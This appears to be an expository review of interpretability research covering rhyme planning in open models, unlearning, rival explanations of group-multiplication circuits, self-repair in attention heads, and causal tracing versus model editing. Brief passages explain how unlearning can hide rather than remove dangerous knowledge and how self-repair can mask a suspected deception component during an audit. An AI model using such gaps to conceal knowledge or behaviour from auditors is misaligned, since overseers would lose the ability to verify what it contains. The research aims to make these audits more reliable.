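Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that in the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, so failing to find planned words in those poems is not evidence that the model improvised.

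### Tests on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic don't have Haiku's weights, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters). They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later word and if suppressing the feature early on both removed that word and changed the words before it. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met both conditions. Features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised the line.

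The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python indexes as 1. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Finding that a model improvises in verse therefore doesn't show that it never plans.

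In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a more extensive search in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word at the newline had a strong effect, but it was different from the one Lindsey and colleagues saw. In Gemma 2 2B, the new word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line did not change.

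A feature-based search can fail because it has the wrong features, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't need features. Jacopin took two poems that were identical up to the newline except for the rhyme word, and copied all of one poem's newline activations into the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed well enough for this test, the rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a switch rate of 1.4 per cent. The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they held some information about the rhyme word, but replacing them had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

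This negative result is much more informative than most because it includes an estimate of how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Jacopin calls it "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the finding in Haiku. The work also uncovered a false positive in Jacopin's earlier analysis, which had reported rhyme features active at the last token of the prompt. The code had read the activations from the wrong point in the network, and those features were exactly zero at the right point.

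### Whether size explains the difference

Part of the difference seems to come from model size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the correct continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" was "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" in such cases. It had features for the coming noun, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often chose wrongly, but strengthening the same kind of feature improved their answers, so they had a weaker version of the mechanism.

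Results for couplets were mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. However, the earlier words in the second line did little to prepare for it. The models could reach the new rhyme just as easily from their original second line as from the one they wrote under the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen describe this as forward planning (a representation that causes a later word) without much backward planning (choosing the earlier words to suit it). Lindsey and colleagues had found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

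Model size doesn't explain everything, though. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme well. They then patched in newline activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output switched to that rhyme in 63 per cent of samples at the best layer (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Patching the last word of the first line worked in those two models at every layer, so they seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when generating the rhyming word. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the newline.

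Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) disagree about the small models in *What's the plan?* They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning is universal. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. They changed the rhyme by adding a direction to the activations at either the newline or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. But altering the last word changes what the model has to rhyme with, so a model that improvises, and looks back only when it reaches the end of the second line, would also switch rhymes.

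Their other test is harder to dismiss. They took the second lines that a model had written, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them without seeing the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. This suggests that the planned rhyme does influence the middle of the line, which is the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed to find in Qwen's couplets. This part of the dispute is still open, but there is better evidence that small models don't keep a usable plan at the newline.

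The GPT-2 result wasn't wrong. Wu and colleagues measured something different in a much smaller model, and their data already pointed to more preparation in larger ones. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans, since a 27-billion-parameter model passes a test that a 70-billion-parameter model fails, and a 2-billion-parameter model plans in code but apparently not in verse. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task it was trained for. A negative result about planning in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and auditors would need to repeat the test on the model and the kind of task they care about.

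### Knowledge that unlearning hid

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks or create biological weapons, while leaving its other abilities intact. The obvious check is to ask the model about the subject, but this black-box test can produce a false report of absence, because a model that can no longer answer may still contain the knowledge.

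The five-feature network from the first section shows why that doesn't follow. A falsehood produces the activation (−0.81, 0.59) and scores 1 on its spoke. The output step subtracts 0.31 from that score, which leaves 0.69. Suppose further training changes only the amount subtracted on this spoke, from 0.31 to 1. The output for falsehood is then always zero, as it would be if the network had dropped the feature. But a falsehood still produces the activation (−0.81, 0.59), which a probe could read as well as before.

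Real unlearning methods change many more weights, but they too may either remove information from the weights or only make it harder to access. Deeb and Roger note that it had long been unclear which of these happens, and they proposed a test for removal. When they applied the test to existing methods, they recovered about 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

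Their result means that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that knowledge was removed, because the model would also fail to answer if the knowledge were successfully hidden. The result doesn't rule out a method that does remove knowledge. But developers who say that a model no longer has some dangerous knowledge need a test that would detect hidden knowledge. Without one, they can claim only that the model didn't reveal the knowledge under the conditions they tried.

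## Circuits given a second explanation

Researchers can agree that a network performs a task perfectly, and even on which neurons it uses, but still disagree about how those neurons compute the answer. In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained the same small network on the same task and published three different explanations.

### Clock arithmetic and rearrangements

The task is to combine members of a *group*, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member leaves the others unchanged, every member has another that undoes it, and (ab)c equals a(bc). For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2, adding 12 changes nothing, and adding 7 undoes adding 5.

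Rotations follow the same rule. If each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. A two-by-two matrix can describe each rotation, and multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, which is different from a representation in the sense of information encoded in activations. Nanda and others had already found the entries of these matrices, which are sines and cosines, inside networks trained to add on a clock with 113 hours.

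Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use matrices in this way for any finite group. Their main example was S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, passes them through one layer of 128 neurons, and gives a score, or *logit*, to each of the 120 possible results. It should give the highest score to the result of doing a and then b.

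Suppose the permutation a swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, and b then swaps the objects in positions 2 and 3. The object that starts in position 1 moves to 2 and then to 3. The object that starts in position 2 moves to 1, the one that starts in 3 moves to 2, and the other two stay where they are.

To get this answer with matrices, we can write each rearrangement as a five-by-five grid, with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves the object in position i to position j, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the grids for a and b gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. Multiplying that by the grid that undoes a candidate answer, then adding up the diagonal, gives the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place. The correct answer scores 5, and b alone scores 3 because it puts three objects in the right place.

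Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their network does this with four-by-four matrices. These leave out a part of the grid that is the same for every rearrangement, which lowers each score by 1. The network also uses a single number, which is +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

The researchers had several kinds of evidence for their account. Two patterns predicted by the matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the matrices accounted for nearly all the variance in the weights that encode the inputs. From the neurons' activations, they could reconstruct the four-by-four matrix for the combined rearrangement almost exactly. Removing that matrix's directions from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the directions for a and b separately had no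 effect. The account also fitted networks trained on six other groups, although networks with different random starting weights often learned different matrices.

### The same neurons, read as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons respond to only one fact about each input, such as where *a* sends the object in position 1. That fact sorts the 120 rearrangements of five objects into five sets of 24. The set that leaves the object where it is forms a *subgroup*, because combining any two of its members gives another member, and the five sets are called its *cosets*.

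An example adapted from theirs shows how such neurons could find the answer. The neuron for "1 to 3" adds two values. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether a sends the object in position 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether b fills position 3 from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two values cancel exactly when the object from position 1 ends up in position 3. With the swaps above, four such neurons give:

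| Neuron | a sends the object to | b fills the target from | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 (wrong) | 1 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |

An active neuron lowers the scores of the candidates that make its move. The third row is a problem because ReLU turns the −2 into a zero, which looks the same as a correct move. Stander and colleagues suggested that the network compensates with extra neurons that have the opposite signs.

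Across 228 networks, over 99.2 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within them. The team also tested the coset account's predictions by changing the networks. Flipping the sign of one input's values, which stops the two inputs' values cancelling, reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, while flipping both left it at 100. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would turn the −2 in the third row into a 2, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account does not predict that improvement.

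Most of the evidence for matrices also fits the coset account. Scoring a candidate by the cosets it shares with the right answer amounts to counting the objects it puts in the right place. The matrix calculation does the same, so both accounts predict similar logits. Reconstructing the matrix doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Its entries are combinations of facts about which object goes where, so anyone can assemble them from a network that has computed those facts, even if it never multiplied two matrices. Decoding something from activations doesn't show how the network uses it, which is an old problem with probes. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the even-or-odd number.

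### Explanations scored by what they can prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly and that every network they examined had both properties. But the matrix account did not explain how ReLU could multiply matrices, and the coset account did not explain which values the neurons use or how their outputs combine.

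Their own explanation fills these gaps. In the simplest circuit for S₅, there is a neuron for each of the 25 possible moves, and all 25 use the same five numbers, s₁ to s₅ (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example). The neuron for "i to j" computes

ReLU(s_p − s_q),

where p is the position to which a sends object i, and q is the position from which b fills j. When it is active, it lowers the score of every candidate that makes the move, relative to the other candidates.

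This arrangement doesn't need the extra neurons. Any candidate makes five moves, so five neurons can lower its score. Before ReLU, their five sums add up to zero, because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Every sum is zero if the candidate is correct, but if it is wrong, some sums are not zero, so at least one must be positive, and that neuron lowers the candidate's score. Candidate b in the example makes both wrong moves in the table. ReLU sets the −2 from the first to zero, but the 2 from the second still lowers b's score.

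S₅ has two sets of four-by-four matrices that a network could use, and in the first study Chughtai and colleagues could not say why networks learned one much more often than the other. The new explanation also accounts for this difference, because the smallest circuit for the common set needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rarer set needs 100.

Wu and colleagues compare the explanations by how much accuracy they can prove using each one. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculate the right answer's lead over every other candidate. Then they calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be correct. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof has to be faster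 than that to count as evidence of understanding.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S₅, all perfectly accurate. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Proofs based on the researchers' own account guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. In many of the failures, the neurons did not all use the same five numbers, or some of the 25 pairs were missing. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

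A bound of 0 per cent doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning the informal explanation into a proof, and they say these may have been too pessimistic. More damagingly, when they repeated the experiments that had persuaded Stander and colleagues, this time on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results still appeared to support it. The experiments could have ruled the account out, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

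Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, have since tested something the accounts have in common. These networks memorise their training examples quickly but only much later learn to handle new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. From the multiplication table alone, the researchers calculated which 16 of the 120 dimensions the network's input weights should end up using, although the calculation left a choice between two equally small options. Confining the weights to those dimensions from the start cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. This result is better evidence than a fit to a finished network, because they made the prediction before training. But it concerns the information the network uses, so it can't settle how the neurons combine that information.

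### Removing the main heads changed little

In the group networks, ablation gave dramatic results that fitted more than one explanation. In language models, it can also make an important part look unimportant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this while studying how GPT-2 small predicts the next word after prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across such prompts, the model gives the correct name (here "Mary") a higher logit than the repeated name ("John") 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

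Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that John's name occurs twice, others direct attention away from it, and three *name mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

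Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although it should have ruined the model's performance. Eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now pushed the output towards the right name. Wang and colleagues called them *backup name movers*. If they had started with this ablation and ignored effects below 10 per cent, they would have concluded that the model's main heads for this task were not involved in it.

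Even with the backup heads included, the circuit was incomplete. If it contained everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage to both. The damage was similar when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets of heads that made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a 2024 study discussed below, notes that few researchers run this test because it is complicated and computationally demanding.

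### Why the damage disappears

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had led GPT-2 to compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. The effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later parts of the model restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

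The effect is now usually called *self-repair*. Researchers measure it by comparing a head's *direct effect* with the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head adds to that logit through the residual stream, excluding its influence on later parts of the model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

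Self-repair can happen without any part acting as a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small, where two heads lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair after the name movers are removed, while the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

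Ablation itself produces some of the repair. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it gets scaled up. If the correct token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2 per cent adds 0.3, which would explain all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, though they treat the figure as rough.

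They also found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. This is less of a problem for finding circuits than it may seem, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when repair hides part of their effect. It is a serious problem for a report of absence. An auditor who ablates a suspected deception component and sees no change in behaviour has not shown that the component was inactive. Measuring its direct effect, or checking whether later parts changed when it was removed, might reveal that it had been contributing. (Interventions can also err the other way, as with the disputed patching illusions.)

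### Heads with more than one job

The word "backup" also turned out to be misleading. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with every other head intact. These heads are backups only on the sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

*Induction heads*, which complete repeated sequences, have needed a similar correction. GPT-2's circuit for names includes two of them, which work with the heads that detect duplicates to signal where John's name first appeared, rather than supplying the next word. When Wang and colleagues changed that position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they disrupted the heads that read it. Changing the names while keeping their positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

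Researchers had also credited induction heads with much of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and found that this ability depends mainly on a different kind of head, which encodes what the task is. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Self-repair could make induction heads look less important than they are, but Rushing and Nanda informally observed that these heads don't seem to be repaired.

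### Different circuits for the same computation

If a model has two routes to an answer, removing either one may do little damage. This is a problem for programs that find circuits by deleting connections one at a time and keeping those that seem to matter, because small differences in the inputs can decide which route remains.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the next token of a repeated sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which looks like evidence that the models process rare tokens in a special way.

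The connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the tokens were equally common. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that there was no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

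This is a negative result, and the researchers tested whether their method could have given a positive one. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the model used different parts for each task, and the method detected the difference. The researchers also report that their test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. The test compared only connections between whole components, so the models may still treat rare tokens differently at the level of individual features.

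Their result doesn't mean that different circuits always do the same thing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may solve a single task in several ways, and that averaging over all the examples blends these into one circuit. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the circuit for two operands failed on three. Both studies had to run each circuit on the other circuit's inputs, because comparing lists of connections would not have shown whether the circuits did the same thing.

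### How stable circuits are

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues make the best case that findings about circuits last. They followed circuits for four simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Individual heads later gained or lost roles, sometimes well into training, but the overall method for picking the right name stayed the same and was similar across model sizes.

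The method lasted, but the list of heads that carry it out did not, and some details of the method changed too. The heads that suppress repeated names work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but they help in the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, because there they suppress the wrong name more. Someone who used the GPT-2 circuit to predict the effect of removing those heads from one of those models would get the direction wrong.

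Researchers' labels for heads can also be less reliable than the circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent reanalyse published circuits. The agent disagreed with Tigges and colleagues, who had labelled one head as attending to the previous token. In a test on 150 examples of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Haklay and colleagues also warn against treating an agent's agreement with published work as independent confirmation, since their agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the papers.

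Finding the same circuit in many models also doesn't show that its explanation is right. The matrix account fitted every group network that Chughtai and colleagues trained, across seven groups and two architectures, but it didn't explain how the neurons did the multiplication.

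## Where a language model stores a fact

Researchers have also tried to find where a language model stores individual facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. A reliable answer would let them correct a fact where it is stored, or check whether a model still holds dangerous knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) concluded that facts are stored in the MLPs of a model's middle layers. They identified these layers with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, then supported the conclusion by editing a middle layer to change the model's answer.

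### Causal tracing and editing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting lists of the tokens in "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
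3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of that activation is how far the right answer recovers:

effect = P(Seattle, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that the middle MLPs take an input that encodes the subject and add stored facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this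 information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact.

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. An MLP's last step multiplies an internal activation k by a matrix W. ROME takes the k that the subject produces, searches for an output v that would make the model name a different city, and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, with u scaled so that uᵀk = 1.

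The layer then gives W′k = v for this subject, and its output barely changes for activations with almost no component along u. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. Edits around layer 18 carried over best to new wordings. This was close to the peak in the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation.

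### Edits that work where tracing finds little

The match was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for each fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, they calculated the share of the probability lost to noise that tracing recovered. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a layer that brought it back to 0.462 would score 50 per cent. Then they edited the fact at that layer and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

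For many facts, tracing pointed to layers that researchers do not usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet the average edit achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, the tracing effect explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent.

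These figures could understate the value of tracing, because there is little variation to predict when nearly every edit succeeds. But tracing did little better on harder measures. When Hase and colleagues scored edits on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and, in a task that closely resembles tracing, forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variance in the main measure of success.

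These results mean that finding no tracing effect at a layer doesn't show that the fact is absent from that layer. Editing had seemed to confirm the locations found by tracing, but it can't do so if it works about as well in layers where tracing finds little effect. Tracing alone can't rule out a layer either, because it tests whether restoring one part is enough to bring back the answer while the rest stays corrupted. Suppose three layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and the model gives that answer only if the total reaches 2. Restoring any one layer would not change the answer, so all three would seem to play no part in it. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes this less likely, but Hase and colleagues found that where the effect peaks also depends on how many layers are restored.

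A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there, since the edit may override what other layers supply. Hase and colleagues conclude only that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they still think tracing shows where activations carry factual information. But a developer who removes dangerous knowledge from the layers that tracing identifies can't assume that the other layers hold none of it.

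Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in evidence about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and adding a direction to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. The same method did much worse on random heads, which suggested that the chosen ones were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five, none with high probe accuracy, where editing that head alone was about as effective as retraining the whole model to be truthful.

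Recent results on tracing facts are mixed. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing assigned three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layers 12, 16 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that write by filling in masked words. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in *Moir* (2026) and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Their edits may well succeed, but when edits work in so many layers, success is little evidence that tracing identified the right ones.

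### How a patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation for why edits work in so many places. They showed that patching one direction can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They call this effect an *interpretability illusion*.

In an example adapted from theirs, an MLP computes two numbers, h₁ and h₂, while the answer bypasses it as a third number, h₃. The output is

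y = h₃ + 2h₂,

where a positive value means Paris and a negative one means Rome. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, h₁ and h₃ are both 1. On one about the Colosseum, both are −1. On every prompt, h₂ is 0. So h₁ distinguishes the landmarks but can't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but never changes. An experimenter now runs the Colosseum prompt and copies in parts of the MLP's activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt:

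| Copied from the Eiffel Tower run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 (Rome) |
| h₁ only | 1 | 0 | −1 (Rome) |
| h₂ only | −1 | 0 | −1 (Rome) |
| Both | 1 | 0 | −1 (Rome) |
| The diagonal direction only | 0 | 1 | 1 (Paris) |

The diagonal direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), project onto it with values 1/√2 and −1/√2. These differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). That makes h₂ equal to 1, which no real prompt does, and the answer switches to Paris. Someone who tried only this patch would conclude that the MLP encodes the city along v, although copying the MLP's entire activation changes nothing.

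In a real model, GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers internally but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions, like h₁, have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues returned to the task of choosing between Mary and John and looked for directions that encode which name came first. They searched the residual stream and an MLP that had seemed to contribute little to the task, using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction best produces a desired change when patched. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

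| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part can't affect the output or, for the residual stream, isn't read by the name mover heads. Removing it took away most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one such direction. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use, regardless of where the model stores the fact. This error assigns a role to a part that the model doesn't use. Backup heads can cause the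 opposite error by hiding the role of a part that it does use.

### Whether these directions are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can fail the same test. Both sides agree that h₃ carries the answer in the example. If we treat all three numbers as one layer, as the original example does, the h₃ direction is (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the first part alone keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so the output moves from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1. Under this test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

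That figure comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, without rescaling it to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and at that length the output does reach 1. But the diagonal direction then passes the test too, because its connected part lies along the same line. A network with a single output number is too simple to show whether the test can separate genuine directions from illusory ones, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

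Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the reduction still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with this effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts because each direction came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any other.

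The two teams agree on more than the reply's title suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and also found the information mainly in the residual stream, where patching changed the answer about 70 per cent of the time. They accept that directions like the diagonal one are common, but regard them as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two active parts whose effects normally cancel, and that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation. They think cancellation is unlikely because it would have to happen in very many MLPs. I find their view more convincing as an account of what the model does on ordinary prompts, although an unusual input might still activate the dormant route.

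Part of the discussion has since moved to whether interventions produce activations unlike those from real inputs, as the diagonal patch does, which researchers can measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such differences with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. Christopher Potts worked on both this paper and the reply. Some of the differences are harmless because later layers don't respond to them, but others can activate hidden routes and make a false explanation appear correct. Grant and colleagues say that which differences are harmful depends on what the researcher claims.

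### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Distributed alignment search usually assumes that a model encodes each variable along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly general conditions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. A match is therefore informative only alongside an assumption about how the model encodes information, much as a flexible probe's accuracy is hard to interpret alone.

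In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. They want the abstract to specify whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For the circuit that chooses between Mary and John, one assumption would be that patching doesn't activate other routes.

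Lin and Liu also audited ten well-known, hand-picked papers. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score, such as how much a patch changed the output, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so partly. In a second audit of 30 papers, two readers looked for the same problem and found it in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the readers' disagreements. None of the 30 appeared to have a section on assumptions, but this adds almost nothing to the first audit because the readers saw only abstracts and publication details and would probably have missed such a section.

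## Neurons judged unreadable in 2023 and readable in 2026

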